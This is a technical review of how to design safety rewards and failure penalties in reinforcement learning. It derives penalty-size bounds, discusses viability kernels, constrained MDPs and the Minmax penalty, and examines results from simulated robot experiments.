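# Reward design for safety policies: penalties, required properties and pitfalls

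## What a safety reward has to teach

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it comes to favor the actions that lead to the most reward in the long run. A safety policy is a controller trained this way solely to keep a system out of states that its designer has declared unsafe, such as a collision or a fall. The reward used to train it is the safety reward. Writing one is harder than it looks, because a crash usually becomes unavoidable some time before it happens, and a penalty for crashing doesn't mark that earlier point for the learner.

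### States, actions and discounted reward

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto set out in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A car's state must include its speed as well as its position, because a car parked a metre from the curb and a car passing the same spot at 80 km/h have very different futures.

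The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on. Over an unlimited future that sum can be infinite, so the theory multiplies each later reward by one more factor of γ, the discount factor, a number below 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A reward of 1 at every step for ever then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

The discount factor γ also changes how much the agent values future rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a short corridor with a reward of 1 at one end. If γ is 0, only the cell next to the goal has any value, because rewards beyond the next step don't count. If γ is 1, every cell and direction has the same value because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the values don't show which way to go. If γ is 0.9, cells nearer the goal have higher values, and the agent takes the shortest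 path.

For failures the preference is reversed, and later is better. In Sutton and Barto's example, a cart must keep a hinged pole upright, and the reward is −1 when the pole falls and 0 at all other times. A fall K steps from now contributes −γ^(K−1) to the return, so the agent does best by delaying the fall as long as possible. At γ = 0.99, a fall reduces the return by 0.91 if it is 10 steps away, by 0.37 if it is 100 steps away, and by less than 0.0001 if it is 1,000 steps away. The same chapter also gives an alternative reward of +1 for every step without a fall. Both rewards favour keeping the pole up, though they produce very different returns.

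### Values and backups

The value function V(s) is the best discounted return obtainable from state s. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. V(s) is therefore the largest Q-value in s, and an agent with a correct Q-function needs no further planning because it can take the action with the highest Q-value.

Neither function requires anyone to add up an infinite series. When an action leads with certainty to one next state s′, the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

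Q(s, a) = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Learning algorithms compute this sum from their current estimates and replace the action's estimated value with the result. This update is called a Bellman backup. Repeated backups spread the effect of a reward from the state where it is received back to the states that lead there.

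In a toy example, a car drives along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step the driver either coasts, which keeps the speed the same, or brakes, which lowers it by one. The car then moves as many cells as its speed. Hitting the wall gives a reward of −1 and ends the run. Every other step gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Each state is a pair (distance, speed).

- From (1, 2) even braking moves the car one cell, into the wall. The value is −1.
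- From (3, 3) coasting hits the wall at once, while braking leads to (1, 2). The value is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9.
- From (6, 3) coasting leads to (3, 3), so its Q-value is 0.9 × (−0.9) = −0.81. Braking leads to (4, 2), from which the car can stop in time, so its Q-value is 0.

Only the wall was labelled as dangerous. The backups propagated the effect of that label to earlier states, including (3, 3), so the agent had a reason to brake six cells away from the wall.

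### Where failure becomes unavoidable

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) describes the same situation with a full-sized car that must not hit the curb. At 80 km/h and one metre from the curb, the car will hit it even under the hardest braking, while the same car a kilometre away has many ways to avoid it. All possible states fall into three groups. The failure set contains the states that the designer declares the system must never enter. An irrecoverable state lies outside the failure set, but every sequence of actions from it ends in failure. The safe set contains the states from which the system can avoid failure for all time. The time to failure of an irrecoverable state is the largest number of steps by which any choice of actions can delay failure. For the toy car at (3, 3), it is two.

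The border between safe and irrecoverable states depends on the physics. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 31 metres to stop from 80 km/h. On an icy road, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 123. The curb and the failure set are the same in both cases, but some 90 metres of road that were safe in summer are irrecoverable in winter at that speed (leaving steering aside). *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023), which also uses the example of a fast car on a slippery surface, states that the practitioner specifies the failure set in advance, and that this set and the dynamics then uniquely determine the safe and irrecoverable sets. The border therefore has a correct location, but the designer doesn't know where it is.

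This is why designers label only the failure set. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) make this restriction explicit in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They explain that marking the irrecoverable states would require knowledge of the system's dynamics. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) give the example of a walking robot in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. The condition "the robot is lying on the ground" is easy to write down, but it is hard to specify which stumbles the robot can recover from, so they leave that to learning.

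The controller has to stay within the safe set, which control theorists call the viability kernel. This is the largest set within which the system can stay forever. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) explains why it isn't enough to forbid only the actions that lead straight into the failure set. Such a rule has no effect until the last moment, and by then there may be no permitted action left.

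Being in that set guarantees only survival. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) gives the example of a toy spaceship with five states. In state 5 the ship has crashed, and in state 4 it is still flying but certain to crash. States 1 to 3 are safe, so a perfect safety policy would allow the ship to enter state 3, even though it could never get back to 1 or 2.

"Safe" has no settled meaning in the literature, so readers should check how each paper uses it. Thomas and colleagues call an irrecoverable state unsafe. Eisele and colleagues call every state outside the failure set safe, even if failure is already inevitable, and call a state "viable" only if failure can still be avoided. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) also uses "safe set" for the states that currently satisfy the constraints, and adds a "feasible set" of states from which the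 current policy will keep satisfying them. The feasible set depends on the current policy, while the viability kernel depends on the best possible one, and this difference matters during training. A half-trained driver crashes from positions that a good driver would survive, so early data contain many failures that began in the safe set. The learner has to find out what the best policy could do from those positions, and its own results are a poor guide to that.

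A safety reward can work with very little information. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots to reach goals with a single bit of safety information per step, which recorded whether the step ended the run in failure. The work built on contrastive reinforcement learning, a method that learns which goals an action tends to lead to by sampling later states from recorded runs. Although the data already contained the failure bit, the established version of the method ignored most of what it implied about survival, because it gave each recorded future the same total weight, however soon it ended in failure. At γ = 0.99, a run that fails after 10 steps contains only about a tenth of the discounted future of a run that never fails, but it counted in full. As a result, robots learned to rush to the goal and fall over. Li and colleagues restored the missing factor,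 so that futures cut short by failure counted for less. The time robots spent at the goal rose markedly in nine of twelve tasks and was at least comparable in the rest.

### Three ways to use a safety reward

The most familiar use is a penalty inside the task reward. A robot earns reward for running forward and loses some for falling, and one policy learns to balance the two. Papers differ on when the penalty applies. Thomas and colleagues freeze the system once it enters the failure set and apply a penalty C at every later step, while Massiani and colleagues apply theirs once, on entry. The same deterrent therefore has very different numerical values under the two conventions. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 at every step from the failure onwards equals a single penalty of 100. Under either convention, a policy can still choose to fail if doing so earns enough extra task reward to outweigh the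 penalty.

A designer can instead train a separate safety policy and make the safety reward its only reward. Eisele and colleagues give +1 for every step within bounds and a single −1/(1 − γ) for leaving them, after which the run ends. (Their bounds also exclude regions where the learned model of the system is unreliable.) Without a task reward, the designer doesn't have to weigh progress against safety, but nothing rewards progress either, so a safety policy driving a car could earn the maximum reward by parking it. The safety policy therefore has to be paired with a task policy. Sue and colleagues train the task policy alongside it and use the safety policy's Q-function as a safety critic to determine when to overrule the task policy. This arrangement is a safety filter, which *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes as a way to "detect and modify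 unsafe candidate actions" before the agent executes them.

The remaining use takes safety out of the reward altogether and makes it a cost with a limit. This is the constrained Markov decision process, around which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) organise the field in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. The environment emits a cost signal alongside the reward. The agent must maximise expected return while, as *PNAct* (2025) defines it, expected cumulative cost stays under a threshold that the designer sets by hand. The designer chooses how much failure to tolerate, and the algorithm determines how heavily to penalise it. Because the limit applies to expected cost, a policy can meet it and still crash sometimes. If each crash adds a cost of 1 and ends the run, and the limit is 0.1 per run without discounting, a policy that crashes in one run out of ten is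 allowed. Only a limit of zero forbids failure outright, and that is the version Massiani and colleagues study.

Experiments comparing penalties with constraints have had mixed results. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) tested fixed penalties against an algorithm that adjusts the penalty coefficient automatically. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, a fixed coefficient of 1 produced policies that pursued reward and incurred massive safety costs, while a coefficient of 5 produced policies that avoided those costs but never learned to earn reward. However, Massiani and colleagues point to a later benchmark on a standard suite of safety tasks, in which penalty methods found useful controllers that met the constraints and outperformed the same algorithm. A penalty can evidently work well if someone finds the right one.

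### What the designer has to settle

In practice, people mostly set the size of the penalty by guessing and adjusting. Massiani and colleagues prove that for deterministic systems some finite penalty is always enough, and that in theory a larger one does no harm. *CSPO* (2026) warns, however, that the large coefficients penalty methods often need can make the learning signal noisy during training and the resulting policy too cautious.

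Another worry is whether learning converges. In the textbook case it does, because each full round of backups multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ, as Murphy notes, a property known as contraction. At γ = 0.99, halving the error takes at most 69 rounds. However, the textbook case assumes bounded rewards, and some safety rewards include a penalty that grows the later the failure occurs.

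Even values that have converged may be of little use for finding the border between safe and irrecoverable states. Suppose that failure gives a single reward of −1 and everything else gives 0. Every safe state then has a value of exactly 0, and an irrecoverable state 1,000 steps from failure has a value of about −0.00004. A safety filter could separate the two using exact values, but it has only a neural network's estimates, and a network accurate to within a few hundredths cannot distinguish them. Sue and colleagues object to fixed penalties because discounting shrinks them until safe and irrecoverable states look alike.

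A good policy rarely fails, so a reward that changes only at failure gives the learner little feedback. Designers therefore add other terms, such as a bonus for staying upright or for keeping a distance from obstacles. Sutton and Barto advise against using the reward to convey how to reach a goal. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Safety terms can cause the same problem. A car that earns a bonus for its distance from the curb can collect more reward by driving in the middle of the road.

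## How large the penalty for failure must be

A penalty is large enough when no policy can earn more by failing than by staying safe. Its minimum size depends on the most reward a system can still earn when it is bound to fail and the least it might earn when it stays safe. In a deterministic system, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, comparing the two takes a few lines of algebra. The next section covers random outcomes, which change the answer.

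### A bound from the range of rewards

Thomas and colleagues assume that every task reward lies between r_min and r_max, and that the penalty C applies at every step from the failure onwards. An action is unsafe if it takes the system out of the safe set, and H is the largest number of steps that can pass between an unsafe action and the failure it causes.

Suppose the agent takes an unsafe action now. At best it earns r_max at each of the next H steps and then pays C for ever. Its return is therefore at most

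r_max(1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)) − C(γ^H + γ^(H+1) + …) = [r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ)

If the agent takes a safe action instead, it can stay in the safe set for ever. Even if it earns only r_min at every step, its return is r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better when

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ) < r_min / (1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives

r_max − r_max·γ^H − Cγ^H < r_min

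Moving the C term to the right and r_min to the left gives

r_max − r_min − r_max·γ^H < Cγ^H

and dividing by γ^H gives the bound:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

The bound divides the spread of the rewards by γ^H because discounting shrinks the penalty by that factor. It then subtracts r_max because a failed system also stops collecting rewards.

Paying C at every step from the failure onwards equals paying C/(1 − γ) once, so dividing the bound by 1 − γ gives the threshold for a single penalty. Thomas and colleagues make the same conversion in their program, which ends the run at a failure and uses −C/(1 − γ) as the value of the failed state. For rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 10, the figures are:

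| γ | Penalty at every later step must exceed | Penalty paid once must exceed | Largest possible task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 10.6 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 18.7 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 164 | 411 | 2.5 |

At γ = 0.99, an agent can collect at most about 9.6 in discounted reward in the ten steps before it fails, and a single penalty of 10.6 at failure cancels that. At γ = 0.6, the agent can collect only about 2.5, but discounting reduces the penalty to 0.6% of its value, so the penalty must be about 410 to cancel the reward.

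The level of the rewards matters as well as their spread. If a robot's rewards only penalize energy use and lie between −1 and 0, then at γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed 1.11 instead of 0.11, or 111 if the designer applies the penalty only once. In the worst case, this robot receives a reward of −1 at every step it stays safe, for a discounted total of −100, so a small penalty would make failing the better option.

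H counts from the unsafe action, so it is one more than the time to failure of the irrecoverable state that the action leads to. For example, the toy car that coasts from (6, 3) hits the wall three moves later, although the time to failure of the next state, (3, 3), is only two. Thomas and colleagues count from the irrecoverable state in their assumption but from the action in their proof. If the longest time to failure is 10, the exponent should be 11, not 10. This correction raises the bound on C only from 0.106 to 0.117 at γ = 0.99, but from 164 to 275 at γ = 0.6.

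The bound also assumes that the agent knows the true value of each action. Thomas and colleagues extend it to an agent whose imperfect model predicts a set of possible next states. If the set always contains the true next state, and the agent judges each action by the worst state in the set, any action with a value of at least r_min/(1 − γ) is safe. However, the sets must be larger where the agent has less data, and far from familiar states there may be no action with a value that high.

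### Why a larger penalty leaves the task unchanged

Massiani and colleagues prove a more general result for a penalty p applied once, when the agent enters the failure set. They assume that an agent in any irrecoverable state will fail within some fixed time, whatever it does. Under this assumption, there is a finite threshold p* such that, for any p above p*, however large, an optimal policy that starts in the safe set never leaves that set and earns as much task reward as any policy that stays in it.

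The proof rests on one condition, which is that leaving the safe set must be worth less than staying in it. In discrete time the condition is

R_leave + γ · (highest value outside) < R_stay + γ · (lowest value inside)

Here R_leave is the highest reward for an action that takes the system out of the safe set, and R_stay is the lowest reward for an action that keeps it inside. The value outside includes the penalty, and the value inside is the best return a policy can get while staying safe.

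If a policy starts in the safe set and eventually fails, there is a last moment at which the system was still safe. A second policy can copy the first up to that moment and then stay safe. Both earn the same rewards until then. Afterward, the failing policy earns at most the left-hand side of the condition, and the safe policy earns at least the right-hand side. Every failing policy therefore earns less than some safe policy, so it can't be optimal. Safe policies never incur the penalty, so task reward alone determines which of them is best. Raising p further lowers the value of failing policies without changing the ranking of safe ones.

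It remains to show that some finite p satisfies the condition. Let T be the longest time to failure and R_out the highest reward outside the safe set. From an irrecoverable state the agent can collect at most T + 1 rewards, and the penalty then costs it at least pγ^T. A larger p pushes the values outside the safe set as low as the designer likes, while the lowest value inside, V_min, stays where it is. Solving the condition for p gives

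p* = [R_out(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min] / γ^T

For rewards between 0 and 1, with V_min = 0, this threshold is exactly 1 higher than the one-off version of the bound of Thomas and colleagues. At γ = 0.99 and H = 10, it is 11.6 instead of 10.6. The threshold is higher because the formula of Massiani and colleagues includes a reward that the agent can collect in the failed state itself.

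The general formula is more useful when the designer knows something about the worst safe state. Suppose the robot can average a reward of 0.5 from anywhere in the safe set, so V_min is 50. The formula then gives a negative number, which means that failing loses more reward than it could gain, even without a penalty. If there is no task reward, every term is zero and any positive penalty is enough. A designer who trains a safety policy separately from the task therefore doesn't need to work out how large the penalty must be, at least in theory.

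A finite penalty can enforce a constraint exactly, although many penalties used in ordinary optimisation cannot. Suppose we want to minimise −x subject to x ≤ 0, and we add a penalty of cx² when x is positive. The minimum is at x = 1/(2c), which violates the constraint slightly even when c is very large. If the penalty is cx instead, it has a kink at zero, and the minimum is exactly 0 once c exceeds 1. *CSPO* states that smooth penalties such as quadratic ones typically become exact only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and that only certain non-smooth penalties are exact at a finite value. The penalty for failure is of the non-smooth kind, because even the smallest possible failure incurs a penalty of pγ^T.

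Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties for hard requirements in deep learning, and their main example shows a case where the theorem does not apply. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. The penalised version minimises cos x + c·sin x, which is always lowest at one end of the interval. If c is below 1, the answer is π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the answer is 0, which keeps sin x further below the limit than necessary. No choice of c gives the correct answer, which lies between the two.

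If ε is zero, however, x = 0 is the correct answer, and every c above 1 gives it. The objection therefore applies to a designer who accepts, say, one crash in ten runs, but not to one who wants no failures at all. Ramirez and colleagues themselves exempt penalties on the violation itself. For limits above zero, Massiani and colleagues likewise conclude that a penalty alone guarantees neither that the policy meets the limit nor that it makes good use of it.

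### When failure can be postponed indefinitely

Both results assume an upper limit on the time to failure, which even a simple system can violate. Suppose a system leans by an amount x, tips over at x = 2, and leans further at a speed of x + u, where u is a correction between −1 and 1. At x = 1, the full correction just holds it in place. If it starts at x = 1 + ε, then even with the full correction, x − 1 grows as εe^t and the system falls after a time of ln(1/ε). That is 4.6 units of time if ε is a hundredth and 13.8 if it is a millionth. The time to failure has no upper limit because the system can start arbitrarily close to x = 1.

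In continuous time, a reward t units away is weighted by e^(−t/τ), where the time constant τ plays the role of the discount factor (γ = e^(−1/τ) for steps of length 1). If τ is 1, the penalty in the leaning system is multiplied by ε for a state at distance ε beyond the border, which makes it pε. However large p is, this discounted penalty is close to zero for irrecoverable states close enough to the border. The value function therefore changes smoothly across the border, without the gap that the condition requires.

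Massiani and colleagues say this conflicts with Lipschitz dynamics, the usual smoothness assumption in control, which limits how quickly two neighbouring states can diverge. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a finite penalty may still work for a smooth system. Proving this would require analysing how steeply the values change near the border, and they leave that open.

Some systems don't linger like this. For example, a car that starts braking from 80 km/h a centimetre too late still reaches the curb within the 2.8 seconds it would have needed to stop. The problem arises in systems that can hover near a balance point, including most legged ones.

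Massiani and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that smooth models are wrong at the border. In a common model of two-legged walking, some robots take infinitely many steps to fall over, which nobody has ever seen. Their other example comes from a study of honeybees, which slow down so much as they approach a surface that in theory they never reach it, but which land because they stick out their legs.

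Physical systems may not follow the smooth model, but the agent often learns in a simulator, which may well do so. Putting the states on a grid makes the time to failure finite, since a system with finitely many states can't postpone an inevitable failure for ever without revisiting one of them. However, the required penalty can be large. For the leaning system with τ = 1, a grid with spacing ε has irrecoverable states about ε beyond the border, so the penalty has to grow roughly as 1/ε.

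### The robot on the shelf

Massiani and colleagues work out one example completely. A robot drives along a shelf of length L = 1 at speed v = 0.2. If it crosses the ledge, it falls for a time T = 1 and breaks on the ground. The task reward encourages falling, because the robot gets −1 per unit of time on the shelf, 0 once it reaches the far end, and +1 per unit of time while falling. The time constant τ is 1.

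A robot standing at the ledge has two sensible options:

- Driving to the far end takes 5 units of time and returns −(1 − e^(−5)) = −0.993.
- Falling returns 1 − e^(−1) = 0.632 on the way down, and then the penalty takes away p·e^(−1) = 0.368p.

Staying on the shelf is better if 0.632 − 0.368p < −0.993, so the penalty p must exceed 4.42. The general threshold gives the same number here, but in most problems it is only an upper bound on the penalty the designer needs.

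The threshold rises steeply as the shelf gets higher and the fall takes longer. The middle column below comes from their formula, and the last column repeats the calculation for a penalty that the robot receives as it crosses the ledge, with everything else unchanged.

| Duration of the fall | Threshold if the robot pays on hitting the ground | Threshold if it pays on crossing the ledge |
|---|---|---|
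| 1 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 13.7 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 295 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 43,900 | 2.0 |

The required penalty grows exponentially with T because it has to make up for a discount of e^(−T/τ). Applying it at the ledge removes that discount, so the penalty only has to outweigh the rewards, which discounting keeps below 1 on either side. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one irrecoverable state leads to another, the designer should penalise the first.

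For a walking robot, the designer might apply the penalty when the body tilts past an angle from which no robot recovers, instead of waiting for it to hit the ground. If the designer sets that angle too low, the penalty also rules out stumbles the robot could have recovered from, and the resulting policy may perform the task worse than it needed to.

A longer time constant also lowers the penalty needed, but only up to a point. With a fall of duration 1, the threshold for the shelf robot is 59 at τ = 0.2, drops to about 4.2 near τ = 1.5, and then rises slowly towards 6. It rises because a robot with a longer time constant counts more of the cost of the long drive to safety, which makes falling relatively more attractive. The costs stop at the far end of the shelf, but in a task where every safe step has a cost, the one-off penalty must grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

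The shelf robot example also shows that positive task rewards outside the safe set and negative ones inside it raise the penalty threshold. The designer usually doesn't know exactly where the safe set's border lies, but can often tell that a reward for speed will also reward a robot that is already falling forwards.

### Penalties on simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues tested their bound on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. All four earned reward for moving forward, with a small deduction for effort. A run ended in failure if the cheetah's head touched the ground or if any of the other robots fell over. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright because it would have put some of the safety objective into the task reward.

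Their algorithm learns several models of the robot's dynamics from its experience. Starting from states the robot has visited, it uses these models to predict the next 10 steps, then trains the policy on a mixture of 90% predicted and 10% real data. After every real run, it recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards recorded so far, so nobody has to choose the penalty by hand. The discount factor was 0.99 throughout.

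There were six baselines. One was the same algorithm with C set to 0, and another also put back the bonus for staying upright. The other four learned without a model of the dynamics:

- Recovery RL trains a second policy that takes over when a safety critic predicts danger.
- Lagrangian relaxation turns a limit on risk into a penalty coefficient and adjusts it during training.
- SQRL does the same and also rejects actions that the safety critic rates as too risky.
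- RCPO subtracts the critic's estimate of risk from the reward.

Thomas and colleagues ran each algorithm five times and compared the return with the total number of failures during training. Their method achieved returns similar to or better than those of the four model-free methods, with far fewer failures. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the model, which lets the agent learn from simulated falls. The version with C = 0 is a better control because it lacks only the penalty. It learned about as quickly but failed more often, which suggests that the penalty itself reduced failures.

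They also fixed C by hand at several values. Larger values led to substantially fewer failures, but the robots took longer to learn to earn reward. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares policies that have finished learning. An agent with a large C explores more cautiously while learning and may take a long time to discover that a risky-looking gait is safe.

The experiments fall short of the theory in two ways. The agent still failed during training, because it had to learn where the danger was. The algorithm also averaged over its models' predictions, whereas the guarantee requires it to use the worst one. Thomas and colleagues found that averaging worked better, probably because using the worst prediction made the agent too cautious to explore.

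The exact choice of H matters less, at least at this discount factor. Nobody knew the true value for these robots, so the experimenters tried 5 and 10 and found that 10 worked slightly better. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, going from 10 to 20 would raise the bound on C only from 0.11 to 0.22, so overestimating H has little effect on the required penalty. At γ = 0.6, the same change would raise the bound from 164 to about 27,000. The bigger drawback of a long horizon is that the model's errors build up with every imagined step.

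### What neural networks change

The proofs treat the value of each state as a separate number, so lowering the value of an irrecoverable state does not affect the safe state next to it. But a neural network stores all its values in shared weights, so a large negative value for an irrecoverable state can also lower the estimates for nearby safe states. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis no longer holds in this case. They leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees the best of the safe policies.

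Recent experiments suggest that a large penalty can make a policy safe but much worse at its task. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained neural-network policies with either a low or a high penalty for violations. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that Thomas and colleagues also built on. In one task, a simulated vehicle was given a winding path designed to leave its lane. In the other, a quadrotor was given a vertical loop that went above a ceiling. The policies had to follow the path as closely as they could without crossing the lane boundary or the ceiling. Each result covers ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes per run.

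| Task and method | Episodes without a violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Vehicle, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Vehicle, method of Yun and colleagues | 100% | 0.53 m |
| Quadrotor, low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Quadrotor, high penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Quadrotor, method of Yun and colleagues | 100% | 0.59 m |

Yun and colleagues propose a method that doesn't rely on a penalty. It corrects each action so that a backup policy, trained beforehand, could still bring the system to safety. Its results show how well a safe policy can perform. The high-penalty policy for the vehicle was just as safe as this method but strayed twice as far from the path and had larger errors in speed and heading. In theory, a larger penalty doesn't change the best safe policy, so most of that gap probably comes from the learning process rather than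 the objective.

SAC raises a further difficulty because it adds a bonus for randomness to the reward to encourage exploration. A setting called the temperature, α, determines the size of the bonus. The optimal policy then picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), which is never zero. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) show in *Viability of Future Actions* that, as a result, no finite penalty is exact. If the agent has only two actions and the safe one is worth 5 more than the unsafe one, it takes the unsafe one 0.7% of the time at α = 1 and 27% of the time at α = 5. A large enough penalty makes these probabilities as small as the designer wants, but the penalty has to grow with the temperature.

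The same work offers a way around this. Once the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, the most likely action in each safe state is safe, and engineers often deploy only that action after training. Training at a higher temperature can even help the deployed policy. Fewer actions are safe near the border of the safe states, so an agent rewarded for varying its actions tends to avoid that border. In tests on a simulated pendulum and a hopper, policies trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger disturbances to their actions. The hopper also moved more slowly, and at high temperatures it sometimes learned to stand still. The proofs again assume exact values and a finite number of states and actions, so designers using neural networks still have to find a workable penalty by experiment.

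## What a penalty accepts when outcomes are random

Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for every trip and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing on each one, however carefully it drives. If the penalty for a crash is C, the average reward for a trip is 1 − 0.001C. The robot maximizes its average reward by making the trip if C is below 1,000 and staying at home if C is above 1,000. No value of C makes it drive without ever crashing, because no policy can do that.

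In a deterministic system, a penalty above the threshold rules failure out, and raising it further changes nothing. When outcomes are random, an agent that maximises its expected return will accept an extra probability Δ of failing whenever doing so earns it more than CΔ, where C is the penalty. Suppose the robot can also take a faster road, which earns 0.02 more per trip and adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing. The robot takes the fast road when C is below 200 (0.02 ÷ 0.0001), the slow road when C is between 200 and 1,000, and neither road when C is above 1,000. A designer who picks C = 500 because it seems large has decided how many crashes to accept in exchange for a given number of deliveries, probably without meaning to.

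Massiani and colleagues proved their theorem only for deterministic systems. They expect it to extend to random disturbances if the safe set is narrowed to the states from which the system can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. For the delivery robot, the only such state is home. An aircraft in flight may have no such state, and in that case they expect penalties to make the policy worse at its task. They suggest limiting the risk of failure instead of forbidding any risk.

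### The Minmax penalty

A designer might still want the lowest risk that any policy can achieve. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) worked out the Minmax penalty, which achieves this whatever the task's rewards are. Their setting has no discounting, and every run must end at a goal or in an unsafe state, so a policy can't stay at home for ever. They call a policy safe if, from every starting point, no other policy is less likely to end in an unsafe state, which means a safe policy may still crash often.

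Their formula uses two properties of the environment:

- The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and all policies.
- The controllability K measures how much the choice of policy affects the risk. For each pair of different policies, find the starting state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most. K is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.

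If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the reward for entering an unsafe state must be below

(r_min − r_max) · D / K

or below r_min, if that is lower. The argument is again about prices. Compare the safest policy with a riskier one. The riskier policy can collect at most (r_max − r_min) · D more along the way, and from some state its probability of failing is higher by at least K. Once the penalty times K exceeds the most it could gain, the extra risk can't pay.

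A chain of four states illustrates the formula. The agent starts one step from an unsafe state and two steps from the goal, and every step has a reward of −1. Walking into the unsafe state returns −1 and walking to the goal returns −2, so the best policy is to enter the unsafe state. Walking to the goal becomes the best policy only when the reward for entering the unsafe state falls below −2. The formula gives the same threshold, since r_min = −1, r_max = 0, D = 2 and K = 1.

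Randomness raises the threshold. Suppose the agent's first move goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, and an agent halfway to the goal also gets stuck for a step a quarter of the time. Aiming for the goal now succeeds with probability 0.75, and aiming for the unsafe state ends at the goal with probability 0.25, so K is 0.5 and the formula gives a threshold of −4. Comparing the two returns directly gives about −2.3. The formula is stricter than necessary here, as expected, because it is a bound that assumes the largest possible gain and the smallest possible difference in risk.

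A reward above Nangue Tasse and colleagues' threshold can still make the optimal policy safe, contrary to their stronger claim that any such reward makes it unsafe in every task. In the chain with random moves, the threshold is −4, but −3 is enough. If the safest route also earns the most, the agent needs no penalty.

### Two policies with the same risk

The definition of controllability has a more serious problem. In the chain, both actions have the same effect in the state halfway to the goal, so two policies that differ only in that state have identical risks. The smallest difference in risk over all pairs of distinct policies is therefore 0. Taken literally, the definition gives K = 0, and the formula divides by zero.

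Nangue Tasse and colleagues get K = 1 by counting only two "relevant" policies, one for each action, but the formal definition has no such restriction. The same problem arises in tasks other than the chain. For example, a robot that can pass a pillar equally safely on the left or the right has two different policies with the same risk. This robot is a counterexample to their claim that every deterministic task has K = 1.

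The main guarantee still holds with a small change. The proof only compares a policy that isn't the safest with one that is, so K can be the smallest gap in risk between the safest policy and any riskier one. With finitely many states and actions, that gap is always above zero, but it can be tiny. If some long detour lowers the probability of a crash by one in a million, the guarantee requires a penalty of a million times (r_max − r_min) · D, and the agent will take the detour no matter how much time it adds.

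Later versions change the method but don't clearly settle the point. A poster by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), also titled *ROSARL*, attaches the penalty to unsafe transitions instead of unsafe states but still defines it by diameter and controllability. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that doesn't use controllability. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty.

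### Learning the penalty from experience

The rule goes back to the 2023 work. Computing D and K exactly would require knowing how every policy behaves from every state, which is far more than a learning agent knows. However, r_min · D and r_max · D are roughly the worst and best returns the agent could get, and its value estimates already approximate those. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore set K to 1 and, whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, replace its reward with

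V_min − V_max

or with the lowest reward seen so far, if that is lower. If the agent's estimates have ranged from −2 to 1, a crash gives −3. All the estimates start at 0, and there is nothing to tune by hand.

In a random environment K should be below 1, so this penalty can be too small. Nangue Tasse and colleagues reply that accidental crashes correct this, because each crash lowers the value estimates, which makes the next penalty larger. That is plausible, but the penalty has no obvious point at which it stops growing. In an irrecoverable state, the estimated value falls to roughly the current penalty. If V_max is positive, subtracting it gives a larger penalty, which lowers the estimate again. Without discounting, this can continue for as long as the agent keeps crashing from such states.

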